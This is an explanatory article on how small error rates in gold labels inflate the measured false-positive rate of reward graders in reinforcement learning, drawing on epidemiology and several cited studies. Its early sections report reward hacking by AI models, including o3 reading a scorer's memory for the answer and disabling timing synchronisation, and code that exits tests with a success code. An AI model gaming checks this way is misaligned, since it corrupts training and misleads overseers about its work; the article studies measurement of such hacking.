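# How Small Gold-Label Error Rates Swamp the Measured False-Positive Rate of a Reward Grader

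## What does an audit measure when it reports a grader's false-positive rate?

In reinforcement learning, an AI model produces outputs, a scoring procedure assigns them rewards, and training makes the highly rewarded kind more likely. For mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from an automatic check. A *reward grader* is the program, test suite or model that does the checking, and it sets the reward by passing or failing each output. Much of the research literature calls it a verifier. Some outputs exploit a flaw in the check instead of doing the task. To find out how often a grader passes such outputs, developers audit it. They label a sample of outputs by a more careful method, compare the grader's verdicts with the labels, and report a false-positive rate.

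Gold labels are sometimes wrong, and their errors carry over into the grader's measured false-positive rate. When exploits are rare, a small share of wrong labels can swamp that measurement. The size of the effect depends on which rate the audit reports, as "false-positive rate" can refer to several different ones.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, describes the usual training method. The model answers one prompt several times, and the grader gives each answer a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The Group Relative Policy Optimization algorithm then computes an *advantage* for each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less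 likely.

Suppose two of eight answers pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each fail about −0.6. If one of the passes was a cheat, it gets the same +1.7 as the honest one. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) also notes that this calculation does not distinguish cheats from honest passes.

In programming tasks, the grader is usually a set of tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers build these tasks. They take a bug report and its fix from a public code repository, roll the code back to before the fix, and give the model the report. They hold back a set of tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. Passing those tests stands in for the real goal, a correct fix.

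Because the tests only approximate the goal, an output can pass without reaching it. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, uses "reward hacking" for any unintended and undesirable strategy that scores highly. A clear case comes from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in 2025 by the independent evaluator METR. OpenAI's o3 model had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring code compared the program's result with a known correct answer and timed the run. o3's program searched the scorer's memory for the answer the scorer had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled the synchronisation step that the timing relied on, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

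A *hacked output*, from here on, is an output that exploits a flaw in the task or the grader and should not earn reward. A *sound output* is one that deserves its reward. Neither definition depends on the grader's verdict, because hacks often fail. METR's staff found many failed hacking attempts when they read through o3's runs. *X-Coder* (2026), a paper on training models for competitive programming, reports a hacking pattern in 60 of 700 outputs inspected by hand, mostly memorised sample answers typed straight into the code. Of those 60 outputs, 59 failed every hidden test.

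Other papers count something as a hack only if the grader passes it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) defines a hack as any incorrect answer that the grader accepts. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) confirms a hack only when the submitted code contains a known trick (such as ending the test process with a success code before it records any failures), passes the ordinary tests, and fails a stricter evaluator that runs the solution directly. Both definitions suit their papers' purposes, but under either one every hack passes by construction, so neither can be used to measure how often the grader catches hacks.

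### Labels from outside

Training records alone cannot show whether a grader is passing incorrect answers. Moya and colleagues proved a version of this for a fixed grader that never rejects a correct answer. They compare two situations with the same prompts, model and grader. Every answer that passes is correct in the first, but some are hacks in the second. The grader returns the same verdicts in both, so training runs the same way and leaves statistically identical records. A monitor with only those records, and no other source of information about correctness, cannot tell the two situations apart.

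To measure a grader's errors, an auditor labels a collection of outputs, called the *audit set*. The auditor's verdict on each output is its *gold label*, which the auditor treats as the truth.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) carried out an audit of this kind in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*. In their tasks, a model rebuilds a piece of scientific software from examples of its behaviour, and a grader compares the rebuilt program's results with the original's on hidden inputs. After they stopped changing the grader, they took 200 cases from 100 fresh tasks, one expected to be valid and one expected to be invalid from each. Two annotators judged the cases blind and agreed on 96% of them, and adjudication settled the rest. The final labels were 100 valid and 100 invalid. The grader had accepted 2 of the invalid cases and rejected 2 of the valid ones,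 an error rate of 2% in each direction.

### The running example with perfect labels

Take an audit set of 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are hacked and 9,900 sound. The *prevalence* of hacked outputs, written *p*, is therefore 1%. The grader passes 10% of the hacked outputs and 95% of the sound ones. If every gold label is correct, the auditor gets this table:

| Truth | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
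|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Sound | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| Total | 9,415 | 585 | 10,000 |

Here the grader produces 10 false positives, which are outputs it rewarded but should have failed, and 495 false negatives, which are outputs it failed but should have passed. To turn the 10 into a false-positive rate, the auditor could divide by any of three denominators.

Dividing the 10 hacked outputs that passed by all 100 hacked outputs gives 10%. This is the chance that a hacked output passes, P(pass | hacked), where the bar means "given". Gupta and Joshi define the false-positive rate this way, with "incorrect" in place of "hacked". Li and colleagues' false-acceptance rate is the same kind of quantity.

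Dividing by the 9,415 outputs that passed gives about 0.11%, which is P(hacked | pass), the share of rewarded outputs that are hacked. Zhang calls the share of rewarded programs that fail a larger set of tests "FP mass", and Moya and colleagues call their version of P(hacked | pass) the hacked share.

Dividing by all 10,000 outputs gives 0.1%, the share of outputs that were both hacked and rewarded. Hu and colleagues track this kind of figure during training for each trick they study.

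Let *p* be the share of outputs that are hacked, *f* the share of hacked outputs that pass, and *t* the share of sound outputs that pass. The three rates are then *f*, *pf* / (*pf* + (1 − *p*)*t*), and *pf*. Only the first does not depend on *p*. If hacks become ten times as common and the grader doesn't change, *f* is still 10%, but the share of passes that are hacked rises from 0.11% to about 1.2%, and the share of all outputs that are hacked and pass rises from 0.1% to 1%.

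The audit of Li and colleagues and the hand count in *X-Coder* show how the choice of denominator plays out on real data:

| | Share of hacked or invalid outputs that pass | Share of passes that are hacked or invalid | Share of all outputs that are both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 10 / 100 = 10% | 10 / 9,415 = 0.11% | 10 / 10,000 = 0.1% |
| *X-Coder* | 1 / 60 = 1.7% | 1 / 566 = 0.18% | 1 / 700 = 0.14% |
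| Li and colleagues | 2 / 100 = 2% | 2 / 100 = 2% | 2 / 200 = 1% |

The first two rates are equal in the balanced audit only because the grader passed exactly as many cases as there were invalid ones. If only 1% of cases were invalid and the error rates stayed the same, the share of passed cases that are invalid would fall to about 0.02%.

The *X-Coder* row also shows how much a measured rate can depend on one output. The only hacked program that passed contained a correct general algorithm, and its memorised answers did not contribute to the pass. By the definition used here, it arguably deserved its reward, which would make the first rate 0 out of 59.

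Denominators are easy to confuse. Zhang sampled programs from an untrained model and ran them against two sets of tests for MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises: the original tests, about three per exercise, and an extended set of about a hundred. Zhang reports a false-positive rate of 15.30% for the original tests and defines the per-exercise figure as the fraction of *passing* programs that the extended tests reject. Gupta and Joshi summarise this result as the original tests accepting 15.30% of the samples that the extended tests reject. That most naturally reads as the first rate, whose denominator is the rejected programs. In the running example, the same confusion would change the answer by a factor of 94.

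From here on, "false-positive rate" means the first of the three. The *true false-positive rate*, *f*, is the share of truly hacked outputs that the grader passes. The *measured false-positive rate*, *m*, is the share of outputs gold-labeled "hacked" that the grader passes. If the labels are perfect, both groups contain the same 100 outputs, so *m* = *f* = 10%.

Although *f* does not depend on *p*, it does depend on what kinds of bad output the model produces, so it is not a fixed property of the grader. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that works without a reference answer, whose false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model producing the answers got stronger (its rate of correctly rejecting wrong answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17). This is one reason they ask researchers to measure graders on the trained model's own outputs, at both the start and the end of training.

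### The same words for a hack detector

A hack detector is a monitor that flags cheating, and its false-positive rate measures the opposite error from a grader's. For a detector, "positive" means "this looks like a hack", so a false positive is a sound output that it flags. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models after training that rewarded hacking, uses the term in this sense. Each monitor in the study was tuned to a 2% false-positive rate on passing outputs that the models had produced before that training. Each therefore wrongly flagged about 4 of the 187 such outputs on one benchmark and about 12 of the 596 on another. METR also uses the term this way when it explains that its staff review flagged runs by hand because its detection methods have a "very high false-positive rate".

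If every fail were read as a flag, the grader in the running example could serve as a crude hack detector, and its false-positive rate would be 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. The same grader and table give 10% under the other convention, which counts a different kind of mistake.

Medical testing has standard terms for these ideas. A gold standard is a reference test that doctors agree to treat as correct. A test's *sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of people without the disease that it clears. If we treat "hacked" as the disease and a fail as the flag, the grader has a sensitivity of 90%, since it fails 90 of 100 hacked outputs, and a specificity of 95%, which is *t*. The grader's false-positive rate is one minus its sensitivity, which a doctor would call the false-*negative* rate, the share of sick patients that the test misses.

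Most studies of graders use the opposite convention, treating correctness as the condition and a pass as the positive result. For example, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) defines sensitivity as the fraction of correct answers that the grader accepts and the false-positive rate as the fraction of incorrect answers that it accepts. Under this convention, the running example has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%; the two labels are swapped, but the counts are the same. Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is 0.85 under either convention. Gupta and Joshi show that this index matters for training because, if the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, they multiply the learning signal by the index.

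### Hacked and incorrect are different groups

The running example contains only hacked and sound outputs. To keep the arithmetic to four cells, it leaves out honest failures, where the model tried to do the task and got it wrong. Real batches contain honest failures too, which is why *SimHack* (2026), a study on predicting hacking before training starts, sorts outputs into "hack", "correct" and "other". An auditor who asks only whether an output is hacked would put honest failures in the table's "Sound" row, which would lower that row's pass rate to well below 95%.

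Most published false-positive rates use incorrect outputs as the reference group. Incorrectness is easier to check than hacking, since an auditor can often run more tests instead of judging what the model was trying to do. But incorrect outputs and hacks only partly overlap. Zhang's incorrect programs read as honest attempts, and a search of those that had earned reward found no signs of hacking. Gui counts retrieving the official fix from the repository's stored history as reward hacking, even though the code the model then submits may be correct. *SimHack* also classes an output as a hack when its solution works but the output shows an intent to cheat.

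The groups can also be very different sizes. In the first full run of the tasks built by Li and colleagues, the model Qwen3.8-Max solved 685 of 3,000, so more than three quarters of its attempts counted as failures. Of the 2,781 attempts that left a working program, 75 replayed an output copied from the public examples, the category closest to a hack in their breakdown.

A false-positive rate measured over all incorrect outputs can hide how often the grader passes hacked ones. Suppose 100 of 5,000 incorrect outputs are hacked, and the grader passes 10% of the hacks and 1% of the 4,900 honest failures. It then passes 10 hacks and 49 honest failures, for a false-positive rate of about 1.2%. If it passed all 100 hacks, the rate would still be only about 3%.

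## How can a two percent label error turn a ten percent rate into sixty-eight percent?

With perfect labels, the denominator of the false-positive rate in the running example is the 100 hacked outputs. An auditor who makes mistakes labels a different group as hacked, and when hacks are rare, most of that group can be sound.

### Counting with imperfect labels

Suppose the auditor labels 2% of the sound outputs as hacked (the *label false-alarm rate*, *a*) and 10% of the hacked outputs as sound (the *label miss rate*, *b*). The labels are then wrong on only 208 of the 10,000 outputs, which makes them 97.9% accurate.

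Suppose also that the auditor's mistakes have nothing to do with the grader's. The auditor wrongly accuses 2% of the sound outputs that passed and 2% of those that failed, and misses 10% of the hacks whether they passed or not. Label error of this kind is *nondifferential*: given the truth, its rate does not depend on the grader's verdict. (Errors that do follow the verdict can push the result the other way.)

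The grader has not changed. It still passes 10% of the hacks and 95% of the sound outputs, so the expected counts are these:

| Truth | Gold label | Outputs | Passed by the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked | Hacked | 90 | 9 |
| Sound | Hacked | 198 | 188.1 |
| Hacked | Sound | 10 | 1 |
| Sound | Sound | 9,702 | 9,216.9 |

The auditor cannot see the first column. The gold labels put 90 + 198 = 288 outputs in the "hacked" group, and the grader passed about 197 of them. The measured false-positive rate, *m*, is therefore 197.1 / 288 = 68.4%, although the true rate, *f*, is 10%.

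Only 9 of those 197 apparent false positives are real hacks. The other 188 are sound outputs that the grader correctly passed, but the auditor counted each as a grader error.

The label errors barely change the other half of the audit. The grader passed 94.9% of the 9,712 outputs labeled "sound", against a true rate of 95%. The difference is small because only 10 of those outputs were hacks, whereas the group labeled as hacks contained 198 sound outputs and only 90 hacks.

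A different audit, with perfect labels, 288 real hacks and a grader that passed 68.4% of them, would produce the same four totals. The auditor therefore cannot tell the two situations apart without outside information about how often the labels are wrong.

### The measured rate is a blend

The same count works for any set of rates. Hacked outputs that the auditor labels correctly make up a share *p*(1 − *b*) of the audit set. Sound outputs that the auditor wrongly labels hacked make up a share (1 − *p*)*a*. The *mislabelled share*, *w*, is the part of the "hacked" group that is in fact sound:

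*w* = (1 − *p*)*a* / [*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

In the running example, this is 0.0198 / (0.009 + 0.0198), or 68.75%, which matches 198 out of 288.

Because the label errors are nondifferential, the sound outputs in the "hacked" group pass at rate *t*, like all other sound outputs, and the hacks in it pass at rate *f*, like all other hacks. The measured rate is then a weighted average:

*m* = (1 − *w*)*f* + *wt*

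With the example's numbers, *m* is 0.3125 × 10% + 0.6875 × 95%, or 3.1% + 65.3% = 68.4%. *m* and *w* are so close only by coincidence. If the grader passed only 80% of sound outputs, *w* would stay at 68.75% and *m* would fall to 58.1%.

The measured rate is thus a weighted average of how the grader treats hacks and how it treats honest work. At 1% prevalence and a 2% false-alarm rate, honest work gets more than two thirds of the weight. Auditing ten times as many outputs would estimate this average more precisely but would not bring it any closer to *f*.

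The formula rearranges to *m* − *f* = *w*(*t* − *f*). Since *w* cannot be negative, the bias in the measured rate is upward whenever the grader passes sound outputs more often than hacked ones, as any useful grader does. The bias is zero if the two rates are equal, and downward only if hacks pass more often than sound outputs, which could happen if a model has learned a trick that works every time. For example, if the grader passes 99% of hacks and 60% of sound outputs, an auditor using the same labels would measure a false-positive rate of 72.2%, well below the true 99%.

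The average of any group made of two kinds of item is a weighted average of the two kinds' averages, regardless of any assumption about the labels. The nondifferential assumption only lets the auditor use the overall rates *f* and *t* for the items in the group. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, checked this kind of weighted average on financial data. Their list gave dates when a rule had detected a jump in US stock-index futures and treated it as a scheduled economic announcement. Official calendars showed that, after some quality checks, 308 of the listed events were real announcements and 473 were not. The average price response across the whole list matched the weighted average of the two groups' responses to within the computer's rounding error.

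The data from Huang and colleagues can also be used to test the formula for *w*, with the detection rule treated as the gold label. The rule flags about 36% of the time windows in which nothing happened. Among 200 first Fridays of the month, 82% had a real jobs announcement, and 9% of the events the rule detected were false. Among 1,569 business days from the middle of the month, only about 10% had a real inflation announcement, and 81.7% of the detected events were false, close to the 82.3% that the formula predicts. The rule was the same for both sets of dates, and the only large difference was the prevalence of real events.

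### How rare is too rare?

Half of the "hacked" group is sound when the false alarms equal the correctly labelled hacks, or (1 − *p*)*a* = *p*(1 − *b*). If hacks are rare and the auditor misses few of them, this happens when *a* is roughly equal to *p*. With 1% prevalence and a 10% miss rate, it happens at *a* = 0.91%, or 90 false alarms among 9,900 sound outputs. The measured rate is then halfway between *f* and *t*, which for this grader is 52.5%.

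*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) gives an example exactly at the break-even point. Out of 1,000 cases, 100 are truly positive. The classifier is right on 80% of the positive cases and 80% of the negative ones, and the reference labels are right on 90% of each. The labels therefore mark 180 cases as positive, 90 correctly and 90 wrongly. The classifier flags 72 of the correctly labeled cases and 18 of the wrongly labeled ones, so it appears to catch 90 of 180 positives, or 50% instead of 80%. Its measured accuracy on negative cases falls only from 80% to 79%.

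In the next table, the grader and the 10% label miss rate are the same as in the running example, but the prevalence of hacks and the label false-alarm rate vary. Each cell gives the measured false-positive rate. The true rate is 10% in every cell.

| Prevalence of hacks (*p*) | *a* = 0.1% | *a* = 1% | *a* = 2% | *a* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8% | 17.7% | 24.2% | 38.3% |
| 1% | 18.4% | 54.5% | 68.4% | 81.9% |
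| 0.1% | 54.7% | 88.0% | 91.3% | 93.5% |

The measured rate depends mainly on the ratio of *a* to *p*. A false-alarm rate of 1% with 1% prevalence gives almost the same result as 0.1% with 0.1%, and both are near the break-even point. Where false alarms are a tenth as common as hacks, the measured rate is about 18%, whether hacks make up 10% of outputs or 1%. Towards the bottom right, the "hacked" group contains almost no hacks, so the measured rate approaches *t*, the grader's 95% pass rate on sound outputs.

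More accurate labels bring the measured false-positive rate closer to the true rate, but slowly. If an auditor halves their false-alarm rate from 2% to 1%, the measured rate is still 54.5% at 1% prevalence. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the measured rate is nearly twice the true one.

Suppose the auditor wants the measured rate to be within two percentage points of the true 10%, so no higher than 12%. The bias is *w*(*t* − *f*), and *t* − *f* is 0.85, so *w* can be at most 0.02 / 0.85, or about 2.4%. At 1% prevalence, the "hacked" group contains 90 real hacks, so it can include only about 2.2 sound outputs. Out of 9,900 sound outputs, that is a false-alarm rate of about 0.022%. The auditor can therefore mislabel at most two sound outputs as hacked, because a third would raise the measured rate to 12.7%.

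The tolerance shrinks roughly in proportion to prevalence. It is about 0.24% when one output in ten is hacked and 0.0022% when one in a thousand is. In the second case, an audit set of 10,000 outputs has 10 hacks, and the auditor finds 9 of them. If the auditor also mislabeled a single clean output as a hack, the measured rate would rise to 18.5%.

### A flawless test that seems to miss half its cases

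For a perfect grader, *f* is 0 and *t* is 100%, so the blend reduces to *m* = *w* and the measured false-positive rate equals the mislabelled share. An auditor using the running example's labels would report that this grader passes 68.75% of hacks.

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated this situation in radiology. To check an image-reading model on many scans, hospitals need to know which patients had the disease. Having experts reread every scan is expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model to extract the diagnosis from each radiologist's written report. The simulation treated the language model's labels for 10,000 cases as the truth and varied how often they were right.

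In medical terms, the label's specificity is 1 − *a* and its sensitivity is 1 − *b*, while the image-reading model's sensitivity corresponds to 1 − *f*. When 10% of patients had the disease, a perfect image-reading model appeared to have a sensitivity of only about 53%.

Chavoshi and colleagues attach two label specificities to this figure, 95% in their abstract and 90% in their results. Only 90% matches the count. Of the 10,000 patients, 1,000 have the disease, and labels with perfect sensitivity find all of them. With 90% specificity, the labels also add 900 of the 9,000 healthy patients to the "diseased" group. The image-reading model is perfect, so it correctly clears those 900, and its apparent sensitivity is 1,000 / 1,900, or 52.6%. With 95% specificity, the labels add only 450 healthy patients, and the apparent sensitivity is 1,000 / 1,450, or 69%, still far below the model's true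 sensitivity of 100%.

Chavoshi and colleagues also simulated imperfect image-reading models and worked out the best and worst results that label errors could produce. One model had a true sensitivity and specificity of 95%. At 10% prevalence, once the label specificity fell below 95%, even the model's best-case measured sensitivity was lower than its true sensitivity. The model wrongly flags 450 healthy patients, so if the labels wrongly mark 540 as diseased, at least 90 of those 540 must look like cases the model missed, however much the two sets of errors overlap.

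### Why missed hacks matter less

Unlike label false alarms, label misses don't bias the measured rate if the errors are nondifferential, because the hacks the auditor catches pass the grader at the same rate as the ones it misses. Suppose the auditor never labels a sound output as hacked but overlooks half of the hacks. The "hacked" group then has 50 outputs, all truly hacked, and the grader passes 5 of them, so the measured rate is the correct 10%. The estimate is less precise because the group is smaller.

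Misses do some harm once false alarms are present, because they remove real hacks and leave the sound outputs with more of the weight. With *a* at 2%, an auditor who missed no hacks would measure 66.5%. Missing 10% raises this to 68.4%, and missing half raises it to 77.9%. The odds that an output in the "hacked" group is sound make the difference plain:

*w* / (1 − *w*) = [*a* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *p*) / *p*]

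In the running example, the odds are 198 to 90, or 2.2. The second factor, which comes from rarity alone, is 99. Halving the false-alarm rate *a* halves the odds, but eliminating misses only lowers them from 2.2 to 1.98. The miss rate would have to rise from 10% to 55% to raise the odds as much as doubling the false-alarm rate would.

An auditor may therefore gain by being strict about what counts as a hack. Suppose a tougher standard of proof cuts the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% but makes the auditor overlook half of the hacks. The "hacked" group now has 50 real hacks and about 20 sound outputs, and the measured rate falls from 68.4% to 34.1%. This is still far too high, and the gain depends on the grader performing equally well on the hacks the auditor overlooks and the ones the auditor catches. If the auditor recognises only blatant hacks, the audit doesn't measure how the grader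 handles subtler ones.

Chavoshi and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their simulation. They measured uncertainty as the gap between the best and worst possible estimates of the image-reading model's sensitivity. At 10% prevalence, raising the label's sensitivity from 90% to 100% narrowed that gap by up to 6 percentage points, while raising its specificity over the same range narrowed it by up to 24 points.

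Label errors on the more common class distort the measured rate most. Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, studied brain recordings from emergency patients, most of which were abnormal. They compared blinded readings, made by specialists who had no other information about the patient, with readings by specialists who had the full record. The accuracy of the full-record readings was unknown, so they tried several assumptions. Assuming 98% accuracy on both classes, they estimated that the blinded readings identified 68% of normal patients as normal. Lowering the assumed accuracy to 90% only on normal patients raised the estimate to 70%, while lowering it to 90% only on abnormal patients raised it to 81%.

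Omurtag and Fenton also explain the mechanism through errors that coincide. As one class becomes rarer, a growing share of the cases where the two readings agree on it are cases where both are wrong. In the running example, the grader fails about 91 of the outputs labelled hacked. Of these, 81 are real hacks and 10 are sound outputs that both the auditor and the grader got wrong. If there were no hacks, only such double errors would be left. Since the grader rarely fails a sound output, it would appear to miss almost all of the outputs labelled hacked.

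### When the group that should fail is common

The running example's labels can still work well when the reference group is incorrect outputs, which are often common. Suppose 40% of the 10,000 outputs should fail, and the grader and the auditor have the same error rates as before.

The auditor labels as bad 3,600 of the 4,000 bad outputs and, by mistake, 120 of the 6,000 good ones. The grader passes 360 of those bad outputs and 114 of the mislabelled good ones, so the measured rate is 474 / 3,720, or 12.7%. The same grader and labelling procedure gave 68.4% when only 1% of outputs should have failed. An auditor who finds that a labelling method works well for incorrect answers therefore learns little about whether it will work for hacks.

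When the great majority of outputs should fail, mislabeled bad outputs contaminate the small "sound" group instead. In the radiology simulation, when 90% of patients had the disease and the labels missed 10% of them, a perfect model's specificity appeared to be about 53%, because the "healthy" group contained 900 sick patients alongside 1,000 healthy ones.

Walker, Slipski and Natanzon (2025), in *Behavior of test specificity under an imperfect gold standard*, studied a more extreme case, using cancer patients. Researchers who work with medical records check a database's death indicator against a reference list of deaths. Walker and colleagues simulated an indicator that was always right and a reference list that missed some deaths. When 98% of the patients had died and the list contained 99% of the deaths, the indicator's specificity appeared to be below 67%. The formula gives 67.1%. Out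 of 10,000 patients, 200 are alive, and the list wrongly shows another 98 as alive. The indicator correctly records those 98 as dead, but they count as errors. If only half of the patients had died, the same list would lower the measured specificity by one point, to 99%.

Walker and colleagues then measured specificity in real oncology data linked to the US National Death Index, at death rates chosen to match the simulation. The results closely followed the simulated pattern.

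For reward graders, this mirror image is the same problem described in different terms. If correctness is the condition to detect, 99% of the outputs in the running example have it, and the gold label is right for 98% of those. The grader's measured specificity then falls from 90% to 31.6%. This is the same situation as in Walker and colleagues, with correct outputs in place of deaths.

### A formula from the 1960s

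Epidemiologists worked out this arithmetic long before anyone trained a language model. Buck and Gart (1966), in *Comparison of a Screening Test and a Reference Test in Epidemiologic Studies*, dealt with measures of agreement between two tests and their relation to prevalence. The second part of the same work, by Gart and Buck (1966), introduced a probabilistic model for comparing diagnostic tests. An online reference collection, Medical Algorithms' *Formulae of Buck and Gart for apparent sensitivity and specificity*, writes out the result. With *S*₁ and *E*₁ for the sensitivity and specificity of the new test, and *S*₂ and *E*₂ for those of the reference test, the apparent sensitivity of the new test is

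[*pS*₂*S*₁ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *E*₂)(1 − *E*₁)] / [*pS*₂ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *E*₂)]

This becomes the formula for graders if we replace *S*₁ with 1 − *f*, *S*₂ with 1 − *b*, *E*₁ with *t* and *E*₂ with 1 − *a*. One minus the result is exactly *m*.

Later statisticians call the nondifferential assumption *conditional independence*, meaning that among patients with the same true state, an error by one test doesn't change the probability that the other errs. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) used this assumption to simulate a test with 80% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The reference test was right for 90% of people with the condition and 90% of people without it. The new test's uncorrected sensitivity came close to 80% only as prevalence approached 100%. It would be about 70% at a prevalence of 30% and only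 34% at a prevalence of 1%, according to the formula.

The bias also appears outside simulations, in tuberculosis data. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) credit Gart and Buck, and a 1969 paper by Greenberg and Jekel, with pointing out that a new test will seem to miss more cases than it does if researchers ignore the reference test's false positives. Hui and Walter's example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the newer Tine test and the standard Mantoux test, in two populations.

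In a school district in the southern United States, 18 of 555 people tested positive on the Mantoux test. The Tine test was negative for 4 of the 18, so it seemed to miss 22% of cases. In a Missouri sanatorium, where tuberculosis was common, the Tine test was negative for 31 of 918 Mantoux-positive people, or 3.4%.

Hui and Walter explained both results with a single set of error rates. They estimated that the Tine test really missed 3.1% of cases and that the Mantoux test gave a false positive for 0.67% of uninfected people. In the school district, where they put the prevalence at 2.7%, the Mantoux error rate implies between 3 and 4 of the 18 Mantoux positives were uninfected. Nearly all of the Tine test's apparent misses would then be correct negatives.

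The model has as many unknowns as the data have independent figures, so its close fit to the 4 out of 18 is not evidence for it. Better evidence comes from 362 patients whose tuberculosis was confirmed by growing the bacteria in a laboratory. The Tine test missed 3.3% of them. If it missed cases at the same rate in the school district, it would miss 4 or more of 18 truly infected people by chance only about 1 time in 400.

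## Which other figures and decisions does the inflated rate mislead?

The 10,000 labelled outputs used to measure the false-positive rate also let an auditor calculate the grader's accuracy and the share of rewarded outputs that are hacked, and estimate how common hacks are. Label errors can leave some of these figures nearly right and make others wrong by a factor of twenty.

### The rest of the audit

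Both columns of this table show the same grader and differ only in the labels. One column uses perfect labels, while the other uses labels that are wrong for 2% of sound outputs and 10% of hacks, regardless of the grader's verdict.

| Figure | Perfect labels | Imperfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on sound outputs | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| Accuracy (verdict matches label) | 94.95% | 93.1% |
| Share of failed outputs that are hacked | 15.4% | 15.5% |
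| Share of all outputs that are hacked | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Share of passed outputs that are hacked | 0.11% | 2.1% |
| Share of all outputs that are hacked and passed | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 68.4% |

The top two rows barely change because sound outputs make up nearly all of their denominators. For the same reason, they depend very little on how the grader treats hacks. If it passed all 100 hacks instead of 10, its true accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point, so an auditor who sees a stable accuracy of 93% to 95% learns almost nothing about the false-positive rate.

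The next three rows follow a single formula. Take any group of outputs chosen without looking at the labels, such as all the outputs that passed, and let *h* be the share of the group that is truly hacked. The auditor labels (1 − *b*)*h* + *a*(1 − *h*) of the group as hacked, which simplifies to

apparent share = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*h*

With the example's rates, the apparent share is 2% plus 0.88*h*, so it cannot fall below 2% even in a group with no hacks. Among passed outputs, the true share is 0.11%, so almost all of the reported 2.1% is label error. A developer would believe that about one rewarded output in 48 was a cheat, when the real figure is one in 940.

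False alarms and misses cancel out when *h* equals *a* / (*a* + *b*), which is 16.7% here. The labels overstate the share of hacks when *h* is below that point and understate it when *h* is above. Among the failed outputs, the share of hacks is close to 16.7%. The auditor misses 9 of the 90 hacks there and wrongly labels about 10 sound outputs as hacks, so the reported share is almost the same as the true one.

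An auditor therefore cannot assume that label errors make a result conservative, because they can inflate it as well as dilute it. Huang and colleagues found both effects in the same financial data. Five seconds after an announcement, the average price response was 0.79 basis points for the real events but 0.48 for the list that included false ones. When they instead divided the response by a typical later price movement, computed from the same list, the false events raised the result from 0.068 to 0.082 because they entered the denominator as well as the numerator. Mislabelled sound outputs also enter both parts of the false-positive rate and raise it.

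### How common do hacks seem to be?

Online platforms face the prevalence problem daily. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of user views that go to content breaking a given policy. Each day, the system draws a random sample of viewed content, weighted towards popular and risky items, and a language model labels it. The system then adjusts the estimate for the weighting. Pinterest has run the system for more than a year.

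Pinterest keeps the true prevalence of its violations confidential, so Dobi and colleagues illustrate label error with hypothetical figures. Suppose one view in a thousand goes to violating content, and the labeller wrongly flags one harmless view in a thousand. About half of the flagged views are then harmless. If the labeller also misses 10% of real violations, measured prevalence is still 90% too high. Misses can lower measured prevalence by at most 100%, but the relative error from false alarms grows without limit as violations become rarer. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling instructions to minimise false alarms, while setting a minimum for how many violations the labeller must find.

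The system normally reports the uncorrected figure. Pinterest corrects it when the labeller's estimated false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence, or when the gap between the model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect. To correct it, Pinterest solves the formula above for *h*. In the running example, the false-alarm rate is 2% and the measured prevalence is 2.9%, so the ratio is 0.69, far above Pinterest's threshold of about 0.1.

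This rule is too lenient for a false-positive rate. If the auditor in the running example cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, the "hacked" group would contain 90 hacks and about 10 sound outputs, which would put the auditor right at the threshold. Apparent prevalence would be almost exactly 1%, because the 10 false alarms would make up for the 10 missed hacks. But the measured false-positive rate would still be 18.4%, because replacing ten hacks with ten sound outputs changes the rate at which the grader passes the group.

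A small change in the labeller's error rate can also look like a change in true prevalence. In three policy areas, Pinterest can reliably detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5%. If true prevalence stayed at 0.1% and the labeller's false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, measured prevalence would rise by about 10%. Dobi and colleagues treat unusual rises as suspect for this reason. When an alert fires, they label the same sample again and send the positives that most affect the estimate to policy experts. The experts usually find borderline material rather than plainly harmless content, so an inflated figure at Pinterest still reflects something that users might dislike. In contrast, an output that an auditor wrongly labels as hacked may not be borderline at all.

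### Choosing between two graders

Suppose a developer has to choose between the running example's grader, A, and a new grader, B. Grader B is better on both counts, since it passes 5% of hacks, against A's 10%, and 99% of sound outputs, against A's 95%.

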